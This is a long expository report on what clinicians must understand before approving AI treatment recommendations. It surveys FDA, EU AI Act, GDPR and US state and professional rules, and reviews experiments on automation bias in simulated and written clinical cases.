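Some of the variation comes from what people think the tool is for. Hatherley and colleagues describe a study by Cai and colleagues in which some participants expected an AI system to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas of an image for the pathologist to interpret. One of the second group said that such a tool "doesn't have to be very accurate". Clinicians want to know how far they can trust the output when they see it as an answer rather than a prompt for their own reasoning.

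Much of this evidence comes from interviews, which show the range of opinion better than how common each view is. It also records what clinicians want, which may differ from what they need. A clinician with no interest in explanations may, by habit, catch a changed creatinine level that a colleague who feels well informed misses.

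## What laws and professional rules require of the approver

Most rules on approving AI recommendations apply to the software or the hospital. They require developers to show clinicians certain information, or hospitals to choose competent staff, but they say little about what a clinician must understand about the patient before approving a recommendation. American medical boards come closest to asking for a deep understanding of the patient.

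### Four conditions for escaping FDA regulation

In the United States, software that recommends treatments may count as a medical device, which brings it under FDA regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance isn't binding. Software is exempt if it meets all four of these conditions:

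1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables those professionals to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about an individual patient.

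The first two conditions concern data and require neither kind of understanding. For example, a single glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses the stream remains a device. A tool that applied the apixaban label to a patient's recorded age, weight and creatinine would probably meet both conditions.

The third condition allows software to inform or influence a decision but not to replace or direct the professional's judgment. A ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation meets this condition. The condition depends on clinicians having their own judgment but doesn't specify what they must know to form it.

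### What independent review requires

The fourth condition is the most relevant to what clinicians must understand. The FDA recommends meeting it by providing four kinds of information in the software or its labelling. The table shows what these would be for an imaginary apixaban tool.

| Information the FDA recommends | What an apixaban tool might show | Understanding it supports |
|---|---|---|
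| Purpose, intended users and intended patients | For prescribers treating adults with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation | Thin |
| Required inputs, how to obtain them and why they matter | Age, weight and a recent creatinine result | Mostly thin |
| Method, data and validation results, in plain language | The label's dosing rule, and how accurately the tool applied it in tests | Thin |
| Relevant facts about this patient, and what is unknown | One of three criteria met; creatinine 1.1, with its date | Thick |

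The FDA also says that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's details to the criteria in a guideline. It says the software should flag data problems such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values. The old creatinine result in the apixaban case fit none of these examples, because it was present and looked normal. However, one of the FDA's model examples, a tool for patients with chronic lung disease, displays the date of its step-count data. A dosing tool that displayed the date of the creatinine result would show the clinician that the result was old.

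Two further examples show how the FDA applies the condition. In both, software searches a database of clinical studies and ranks approved drugs or treatments. One tool is for cancer and the other is for depression. The cancer tool passes because it provides the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and shows the drugs' warnings. The depression tool fails because it does none of these things, so the clinician would have to take its ranking on trust even if it were as accurate as the cancer tool's.

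The FDA also asks for some understanding of the model. A summary of the general method is enough, and the methods it lists include "AI/ML techniques". But a hypothetical tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the FDA's test partly because clinicians cannot see which variables most influenced its recommendations. Dr Parker lacked this kind of information, which goes beyond a list of inputs.

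Some of this information supports thick understanding, but the condition concerns what the developer intends the software to enable and doesn't require the clinician to have that understanding. An exempt tool does not become a device if a clinician approves every recommendation without reading it. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the condition. The guidance comes no closer than this to checking anyone's understanding, and such testing would cover the developer's test users rather than a hospital's own staff.

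A hospital therefore can't treat a tool's exemption as evidence that its clinicians understand the recommendations. If anything, the exemption makes their understanding more important, because the FDA has not reviewed the tool.

### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

The 2026 guidance replaced a stricter version from 2022. According to the law firm Covington, the FDA had previously read the third condition as requiring a list of options, so software seemed to need to offer several even when only one was clinically appropriate. The agency still reads the statute that way, but it now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

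The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) asked the FDA in a letter to make the change permanent and described software recommendations as "only one of many inputs" to a clinician's decision.

A clinician can simply accept a single recommendation, so a list is useful because it provides something to compare. Adding poor options to satisfy a regulator, however, would help no one. Covington also notes that the FDA does not explain how developers should decide that only one option is appropriate. In the earlier apixaban example, the single recommendation was wrong, even though giving only one seems reasonable when the label specifies one dose for each combination of age, weight and creatinine.

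The FDA also changed its reasoning about urgent decisions. In 2022 it excluded software for time-critical decisions under the third condition. It now excludes such software under the fourth, citing automation bias and the fact that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. Software that detects possible sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore still a device, and the practical result is much the same as before. Covington notes that the FDA still does not define "time-critical".

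The FDA regulates the software when clinicians cannot be expected to review its recommendations. This new reasoning makes sense, but regulation can only partly replace the clinician's review because a regulator does not see the individual patient.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Most software that recommends treatments falls into this group. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can do several things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

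- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor how it is working
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or override its output
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it

Understanding the system's capacities and limitations is thin understanding, because a clinician can know that a tool is unreliable in kidney disease without knowing whether this patient has it. Awareness of automation bias is useful, but it is knowledge about people in general. The power to override the system applies to particular situations, but a clinician can have that power without knowing when to use it.

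The duty to enable correct interpretation is harder to classify. On a narrow reading, it means knowing that a sepsis score of 0.8 stands for an 80% risk, or that "5 mg" means 5 mg twice daily. A broader reading includes what the output means for the patient, which requires thick understanding. The Act's example, the interpretation tools available to the user, fits the narrow reading better. However, Article 14 also says oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, and a clinician who can only decode the output will not prevent many patient-specific errors.

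Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Unlike Article 14, this covers the clinician as well as the design of the tool, but only in general terms. A hospital could plausibly argue that it complies by choosing qualified doctors and keeping records of their training. The word "necessary" supports an argument for asking more, because if the hospital relies on approval to catch patient-specific errors, the competence it needs includes the ability to apply a recommendation to the patient.

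These duties do not yet apply to AI medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set them to start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 August 2028. Hospitals should check the amended text before planning around either date.

### How approval can weaken a patient's claim to an explanation

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions generally come with safeguards, such as the right to ask for human intervention. Other articles entitle people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

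A patient's claim to information about an AI system's logic can depend on the decision being both significant and solely automated. A decision about medical treatment can easily be significant enough. But a clinician's approval, which should protect the patient, also allows the hospital to say that the decision was not solely automated, and the patient may then lose that claim.

Whether a clinician's approval takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR depends on what the clinician did. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. For a treatment decision, this comes close to requiring thick understanding.

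The EU's Court of Justice took a similarly practical approach in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a loan. Courts may see a doctor's role differently from a lender's, but by the same reasoning, a hospital whose clinicians accept nearly every dose an AI recommends might have trouble showing that the clinicians made the decisions.

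If the rules work as intended, a patient has a stronger claim to an explanation of the system when the clinician merely clicked "accept". A clinician who thought about the case can explain the decision to the patient directly. The patient most likely to lose out is one whose clinician approved without thinking but left a record that looks like proper review, because the signature looks the same either way and the patient would find it hard to prove what happened.

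The AI Act only partly fills this gap. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in some decisions, even when a human made the final choice. However, it covers a separate list of systems, which includes emergency triage. Most treatment software falls outside that list because it is classed as high-risk as a medical device. Patients still have any rights to information under national medical law.

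### What American medical boards expect

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors. In April 2024 it adopted a policy on AI in clinical practice, which individual boards can follow or adapt. Under the policy, physicians are responsible for how they use AI and for responding appropriately to its recommendations. The policy also says that some systems are so complex that a physician may be unable to explain how they produced an output.

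These two positions would conflict if responsibility required understanding the model. The policy mostly avoids this by calling for the physician's reasons. A physician who follows an AI's recommendation should be ready to explain why, and following it without a rationale may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who departs from the recommendation should document why.

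Of the American and European rules, this policy comes closest to requiring thick understanding. It applies to the clinician personally and covers agreement with the AI as well as disagreement, which addresses Pozzi and colleagues' complaint about rules that cover only disagreements. It still leaves some room for thin understanding, because a physician could give the tool's accuracy as the rationale. A board would have to decide whether that was good enough, and would normally do so only after a complaint. Physicians are also expected to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the AI reached its output, which may tempt them to make one up.

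The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation, puts more of the burden on the tools. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reports that the AMA wants decision-support systems to give physicians information they can understand, evaluate and trust. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said patients deserve care guided by a physician "who understands their individual needs". This describes thick understanding, but it comes from a press statement and is not binding.

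### State laws that require review

Texas and Illinois require a clinician to review some AI output, but the review can be minimal because neither state's law defines what the clinician must understand. Since September 2025, Texas has allowed health practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, if they review the records it creates according to the state medical board's standards. A 2025 Illinois law covering therapy and mental health care bars therapists from letting AI generate treatment plans unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them.

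California law requires insurance reviewers to pay more attention to the individual patient than Texas law requires of doctors approving a treatment. Under a California law that took effect in 2025, only a licensed professional who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues may deny or change coverage because care is not medically necessary. Any AI tool used in that decision must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and cannot rely solely on data about groups. A hospital could borrow this wording for its own approval policy.

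Another California law requires health providers to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their clinical condition. The AMA lists it among the first state laws on AI disclosure. The requirement does not apply if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Even a quick review therefore removes the disclosure the patient would otherwise have received, just as human review removes a protection under the GDPR.

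A federal non-discrimination rule adds a narrower duty. According to the AMA, the final rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, including AI. To do this, physicians need to know how a tool performs for different groups of patients, which is part of thin understanding.

### Who should answer for generative AI

The rules above mostly assume that a clinician can check a recommendation and answer for it. Generative AI, which can draft a whole care plan or carry out several steps by itself, makes that assumption harder to defend. In August 2026, the FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI. The agency stressed that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy.

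According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper suggests assessing risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, adds that the paper treats action under a clinician's supervision as less risky than fully autonomous action.

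Supervision reduces risk only if the supervisor can spot a wrong action. If a clinician approves finished orders with one click and rarely reads the record, the software works much like an autonomous system, even though it is formally supervised. According to Innolitics, the FDA considers software's advice to patients just as directive when it adds "talk to your doctor." The same reasoning could apply to software that adds an approval button for clinicians.

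The paper also suggests testing for some of the problems that clinicians now have to catch. According to Innolitics, the proposed tests include dose adjustments for weight and kidney function, automation bias and, for systems that act in several steps, human checkpoints before irreversible actions. Developers would test the finished product as hospitals will use it, because the FDA says the manufacturer must evaluate the device, not just the general-purpose model inside it.

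The FDA received more than 500 comments offering competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Provider groups want the agency to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, a telehealth group, also called for manufacturer accountability (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-dimensional approach but warns that poorly judged rules could delay access and discourage investment. It wants clinician oversight to be central to the design of the rules.

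In an earlier FDA consultation, hospitals and medical groups similarly said that manufacturers should monitor AI devices after sale. Healthcare Dive reported that many hospitals lack the resources to do it themselves. The argument is strong for a tool's overall performance, because a clinician who sees a few dozen recommendations a week cannot tell whether an update has raised the error rate from 2% to 4%.

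That argument is weaker for individual patients, and the AMA does not claim that developers should be responsible for everything. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a framework the AMA published in October 2026, which gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA has also said that policy should limit physicians' liability for AI errors and performance problems. By mid-November, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported that increasingly sophisticated systems were making it less clear what counts as negligence.

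One fair way to divide the blame is to ask what the clinician could have known when signing. If the apixaban tool did not show the date of the creatinine result, the developer should bear most of the blame for the wrong dose. If the tool showed the date next to a newer result, the clinician could have caught the error and should be held responsible for missing it. The hospital should share the blame if it gave the clinician 20 seconds for each approval.

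A shield that covered all three cases would remove one reason for the clinician to check the date. It is uncertain how much difference that would make, because earlier attempts to reduce automation bias by making people more accountable have had little success. But without any shield, doctors may be held responsible for errors they could not have detected from the screen or the record, even with thick understanding.

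## How often clinicians catch a wrong treatment recommendation

Clinicians catch some kinds of wrong recommendations far more often than others. In a simulated intensive care unit, physicians stopped most of the extreme dosing errors. In experiments where clinicians could spot the error only by comparing the advice with the patient's details, they made worse decisions with wrong advice than with no AI. All these experiments used simulated or written cases, so the clinicians faced no real consequences for a mistake.

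### Extreme doses in a simulated intensive care unit

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive care physicians at Imperial College London, half of whom had at least five years' experience in intensive care. Each physician saw six simulated patients with sepsis and set the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a vasopressor, which raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Far too much or far too little of either can kill a patient. The room had a mannequin to examine, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a nurse played by a researcher.

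The physicians examined the patient and chose doses, then saw the AI's doses on a screen and could revise their own. Finally, they said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses automatically. This question separated doses they merely disagreed with from doses they thought dangerous.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI system. They told the physicians that the tool had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which called for an extreme overdose or underdose. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already raised blood pressure.

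The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure also includes cases where physicians asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. Festor and colleagues think a senior clinician would most likely have rejected the dose. This is plausible but untested, because no senior clinician took part in the simulation.

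Physicians wanted a senior or second opinion in 40% of trials before they saw the AI's advice, and in 57% after they saw unsafe advice. Junior physicians asked for help in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%, though the two groups stopped unsafe doses at similar rates. Asking for help as a safeguard for junior staff depends partly on someone being available to answer, and the researchers suggest that juniors should perhaps use some tools only when they can get senior advice.

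The researchers also tested whether a colleague could talk a physician into a bad decision. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about stopping the dose. Physicians kept to their decision 95% of the time, but the nurse persuaded two junior physicians not to stop an unsafe dose. Two people are too few to show how often this would happen on a ward, where the colleague might also be a consultant with authority over the physician.

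If the tool in the earlier example makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, physicians who behaved as they did in the simulation would stop about 42 of the wrong ones and about 276 of the 950 correct ones. This is a weaker argument for deferring to the tool than it seems, because sepsis has no agreed correct dose and the physicians' own doses varied widely before they saw any advice. Replacing one safe dose with another may do no harm. Stopping correct recommendations at the same rate would be much more worrying for a drug such as apixaban, where the label specifies the dose.

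The 83% is probably higher than hospitals should expect for subtler errors. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have inflated it. The physicians also had no time pressure and followed a think-first procedure, recording their own doses before seeing the AI's. An intensive care physician could reject some extreme doses with only a thin understanding, because hardly any patient should receive them. Others, such as the vasopressor increase in the patient with raised blood pressure, were dangerous because of the patient's condition. The overall figure combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show how often physicians needed a thick understanding to catch the error.

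### Where the physicians looked

The physicians in the simulation wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed these data in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. Their results add detail to the same experiment but do not independently confirm it.

Beside each recommendation, the screen displayed four explanations:

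- how much better the AI rated its chosen dose than the alternatives
- how it expected the dose to change the risk of death in the short term
- the five patient factors that had most influenced the recommendation
- the three past cases that had most influenced the AI's training

The physicians' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. They looked at each explanation more often in unsafe cases (94 times, compared with 75 in safe ones), but the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. The explanations were identical for the safe and unsafe versions of a case, so reading them more closely might not have exposed the error.

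The physicians rated the explanations fairly useful overall, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. A hospital that surveys its staff about an explanation feature could easily conclude that they rely on it when they barely read it.

The physicians did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. Festor and colleagues take this to mean that the physicians weren't investigating why the advice might be unsafe. But the physicians had already examined the patient, and may have understood the case well enough to see the problem at once. They also blinked about half as often when looking at the patient information as at the AI material, and people usually blink less when they concentrate.

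The clinicians may equally well have noticed only that the AI's dose was far from their own. Either way, they would have kept looking at the dose. To distinguish thick understanding from a comparison of numbers, the researchers would have had to ask the clinicians why the dose was wrong, or for what kind of patient it would have been right.

### Errors that only the patient's details reveal

An earlier experiment on antidepressants came closer to testing patient-specific errors. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues gave 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, written cases of depression. Each case included a reason to avoid certain drugs, an irrelevant condition that might look like such a reason, and an antidepressant that had already failed. In one case the patient had heart disease caused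 by high blood pressure, and the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, a common antidepressant that guidelines list as a less preferred choice for such patients.

The clinicians treated five cases without AI and 12 with simulated AI advice, a third of which was wrong. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had scored each possible treatment as 0 for a poor choice, 0.5 for a fair one or 1 for the best. Clinicians averaged 0.36 without AI and 0.30 with wrong advice. Correct advice raised the average to only 0.38, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

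When the wrong advice came with a list of four features of the patient's history that had supposedly led to it, the average score was 0.26. Of the four ways the researchers presented wrong advice, this was the only one with a significantly lower average score than the cases without AI when each was analyzed separately. A list of true facts about the patient can make a recommendation look tailored even when the recommendation ignores the fact that matters.

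The clinicians' confidence averaged about 3.6 or 3.7 out of 5 whether they had correct advice, wrong advice or none, so it didn't indicate when the advice was wrong. Scepticism didn't help much either. Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the AI's treatment 5% of the time, against 34% among those with no familiarity, but scores tended to be slightly lower among the more familiar clinicians. They avoided some bad advice by ignoring nearly all the advice, two-thirds of which was good.

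The scores measure agreement with five experts from the north-eastern United States, and psychiatrists can reasonably disagree about antidepressants. This may partly explain why clinicians scored so poorly without AI, but not why their scores fell when the advice was wrong. These clinicians prescribe antidepressants for a living, and the short written case they read included the fact that should have ruled out the recommended drug. Apparently, knowing about the drug and reading about the patient were not enough to make them connect the two.

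Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem with more realistic cases in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They recruited 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states to treat cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer work properly. The cases came from 45 real patients and included the history, current drugs, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray.

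The AI scored how likely it was that each of three conditions was contributing to a patient's respiratory failure: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have any combination of them. The standard treatments were antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD, so a wrong score was in effect a recommendation to give a treatment the patient didn't need or withhold one they did. Nobody could recognise such an error from the score alone, because each treatment is right for many patients with respiratory failure.

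Every clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. On the conditions where the AI was likely to mislead them, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its scores. Each decision was whether to give a treatment, so random guessing would also have been right 50% of the time.

The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to a version that hid the misleading scores and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". These clinicians' accuracy fell less than the others', though they were just as far into the survey, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the whole drop. It could still have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first.

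However, clinicians who saw the message failed to give a needed treatment more often than clinicians without AI. Before starting, they had all had to confirm that the AI's silence did not indicate whether it had predicted the condition, but they may still have taken the silence as a hint that the patient did not have it. Confirming a correct statement about the tool is a typical check of thin understanding, and here it did not stop the tool from influencing their decisions.

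In both experiments, wrong advice made clinicians' decisions worse even though they had the patient's details. Reviewers who choose the right treatment for difficult patients only 62% of the time without AI will also miss many errors when they sign off on its recommendations, even if they have no automation bias.

### Doubting a recommendation and accepting it anyway

Clinicians can sense that advice is poor and still follow it. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a study in which 59 nurses and nine physicians judged 21 short cases, each with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. After each case, participants learned whether the advice had been correct and gained or lost points.

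The participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. They trusted the wrong ones less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors, but not enough to reject them reliably.

This was a small pilot study, and its acceptance rate should not be applied to doctors who prescribe. Most participants were nurses, nobody checked their credentials, and nearly half may have felt rushed because one of the two sets of cases had a 45-second limit. The gap between participants' trust and their actions is more informative than the acceptance rate. Jacobs and colleagues found a similar gap among clinicians, who rated wrong advice slightly less helpful than correct advice but still chose worse treatments after seeing it.

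One possible reason is that a vague doubt is hard to act on. A clinician who can point to the new creatinine result has a reason to change the dose, while one who only feels uneasy has to weigh that feeling against the tool's good record. If so, thick understanding would help clinicians both form doubts and act on them. Neither experiment asked participants for their reasons, so this explanation is untested.

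Experience only partly protects clinicians from accepting wrong recommendations. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues report that very experienced and inexperienced radiologists were both right about 80% of the time when a supposed AI system suggested the correct category for a mammogram. When it suggested the wrong one, very experienced radiologists were right 46% of the time and inexperienced ones 20%. Training in AI may not be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which errors planted in a language model's advice made physicians reason less accurately, although all had completed 20 hours of such training.

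### Why outcomes did not correct a wrong label

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested the idea that clinicians can discover a tool's mistakes by seeing what happens to their patients. They ran two online experiments in which an AI's classification of patients was wrong throughout.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience imagined treating a made-up rare disease with a drug still under development. They saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive", meaning that the drug was less likely to help them. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked in each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely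 effective).

The labels were uninformative. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The correct rating for both was therefore 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect. Patients had a 70% chance of recovery with or without it, so the correct rating was zero.

| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug does nothing |
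|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "lowly sensitive" | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments and still believed them at the end. As a result, the average physician in the first experiment left about 13 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients without a drug that would have raised their chance of recovery from 20% to 70%.

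Learning probably contributed little to their rating of 51 for these patients, even though it looks almost perfect. In the second experiment, physicians gave nearly the same average rating to a drug that had no effect, which suggests that the outcomes had little influence on their ratings.

The mistake was hard to find partly because the AI's labels influenced which patients the physicians treated, and therefore the evidence they saw. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about three untreated. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones. The first group did better only because more of its members had received an effective drug, but the difference made the AI seem right. To find the mistake, a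 physician had to compare the treated patients in the two groups and notice that the same proportion recovered in each.

In the second experiment, both groups recovered equally often, so even a simple count of recoveries contradicted the labels. But the average physician gave the drug to about 23 of the "highly sensitive" patients and would have seen about 16 of them recover. People easily credit a treatment when they use it often and patients often get better, a mistake psychologists call a causal illusion. The best evidence against the drug came from the roughly 19 "lowly sensitive" patients whom the average physician left untreated, about 13 of whom would have recovered anyway.

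Vinas and colleagues suggest that automation bias and confirmation bias also contributed. The physicians initially believed the label and then used the drug mainly where they expected it to work. In both experiments, physicians who treated more of the "lowly sensitive" patients also rated the drug more effective for those patients. This correlation fits the explanation, but it doesn't establish which caused which.

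The errors may be due more to labels in general than to AI. Neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug. The researchers had also found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with members of the public, who were not explicitly told that the classification came from an AI.

The physicians knew only the name of each patient's disease and the AI's label, with no age, history, test results or other illnesses to consider. The experiments therefore could not test whether physicians can apply a recommendation to a particular patient, which is the main part of thick understanding. They tested a narrower part, whether physicians revise a belief when the evidence contradicts it. The error also differed from both general and patient-specific errors, because neither medical knowledge nor a patient's record could have revealed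 it.

With so little information, the physicians may have been sensible to follow the label. The disease was unfamiliar, nobody had told them that the system was experimental, and they are trained to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate bias from reasonable deference. But these reasons justify the treatment decisions better than the final ratings, because a doctor can follow a protocol and still notice that it isn't working.

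Outcomes are usually harder to interpret in a real hospital because they arrive days or months later, often after several treatments. Real clinicians do know their patients, which could help them question a label, but it would not show them recovery rates across a group. A hospital should therefore compare outcomes itself rather than rely on its clinicians to notice that a tool is sorting patients wrongly.

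### How clinicians reason about sepsis advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients with sepsis, using data from real hospital records. They had no AI advice for one patient and advice from a system called the AI Clinician for the other three. The researchers chose moments when the system's advice differed from what most clinicians had done for similar patients.

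Seven of the 24 clinicians ignored the advice in every decision. Twelve accepted part of a recommendation and changed the rest. They might give the recommended fluid but not the vasopressor, alter the dose, or wait an hour or two to see how the patient responded. Three either followed a recommendation completely or rejected it, depending on how sure they were of their own judgment. The remaining two accepted at least part of the advice every time.

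Their comments include clear examples of thick understanding. One clinician who ignored the advice chose to give fluids because "she's young and doesn't have heart problems", and because she had lost more fluid than she had received. Another objected to a vasopressor because the patient's high blood sugar was probably making her lose fluid in her urine. Eleven of the 24 mentioned further bedside checks that could change their decision, such as raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help.

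Other clinicians relied on something closer to thin understanding. One of the two who always accepted some of the advice looked at a chart of the AI's scores, established that a higher score meant better outcomes, and concluded, "I'm gonna have to go with that." Participants also tended to trust or doubt the AI to the same degree for every type of patient, although a tool may be much more reliable for some patients than for others.

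Clinicians could have good reasons for a decision and still be wrong. One participant insisted that doctors never go straight to vasopressors, but some evidence suggests that giving them early can help. The researchers could not count errors caught or correct advice rejected, because nobody knows which treatments would have been best for these patients.

The study was also too small to reliably measure how much the AI changed decisions. Clinicians chose exactly what the AI recommended in about 42% of the decisions they made with its advice. Those who had not seen the advice made the same choice 33% of the time.

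### Catching an error without understanding it

Most of these experiments recorded what clinicians decided and ratings of their confidence or trust, but few recorded what they understood about the patient.

| Experiment | Main measure | Evidence about understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | Whether physicians would stop the dose | Where they looked, and whether they wanted help |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Agreement with experts' choice of drug | None beyond the choice itself |
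| Jabbour and colleagues | Correct diagnosis and treatment | How likely they thought each condition was |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Trust, and whether they accepted the advice | How difficult they found each case |
| Vinas and colleagues | How often they gave the drug | How well they thought it worked in each group |
| *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* | Agreement with the AI and with other clinicians | Their reasoning, spoken aloud |

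A clinician can catch a wrong recommendation without understanding why it is wrong. Someone who rejects all AI advice would catch every wrong recommendation, but would also reject every correct one. Even a clinician who rejects most wrong recommendations and accepts most correct ones may be relying on a rule of thumb that happens to suit the test cases.

Clinicians can also recognize an error but still accept the recommendation because they defer to the tool or to a colleague. The two junior physicians whom the nurse persuaded had already decided that the dose was unsafe. More information about the patient would probably not have helped them, but clearer authority to refuse might have. A clinician who never connected venlafaxine with the patient's heart disease needs a different kind of help. Both kinds of clinician would appear in the results as having accepted a wrong recommendation.

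It is also unclear how well clinicians catch rare errors. A third of the recommendations were wrong in the intensive care and antidepressant experiments, and just over half in the study of nurses and physicians. A hospital tool might be wrong only once in 50 or 100 recommendations, so clinicians using it could be more prone to automation complacency than those in the experiments.

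## What helps clinicians judge a recommendation

Hospitals can add several aids to the approval step that are meant to help clinicians judge a recommendation for themselves, including explanations, citations, training, warning signals and procedures that ask clinicians to think through the case first. In trials, several of these aids made clinicians more willing to follow good advice, but few clearly helped them reject bad advice.

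An aid such as an explanation can raise clinicians' average accuracy without helping them tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases, and clinicians accept 80% of its correct recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones. If an explanation raises both rates to 90%, they accept nine more correct recommendations and one more wrong one, so their average improves. The most useful trials therefore report separately how often clinicians follow correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

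### Three formats of explanation

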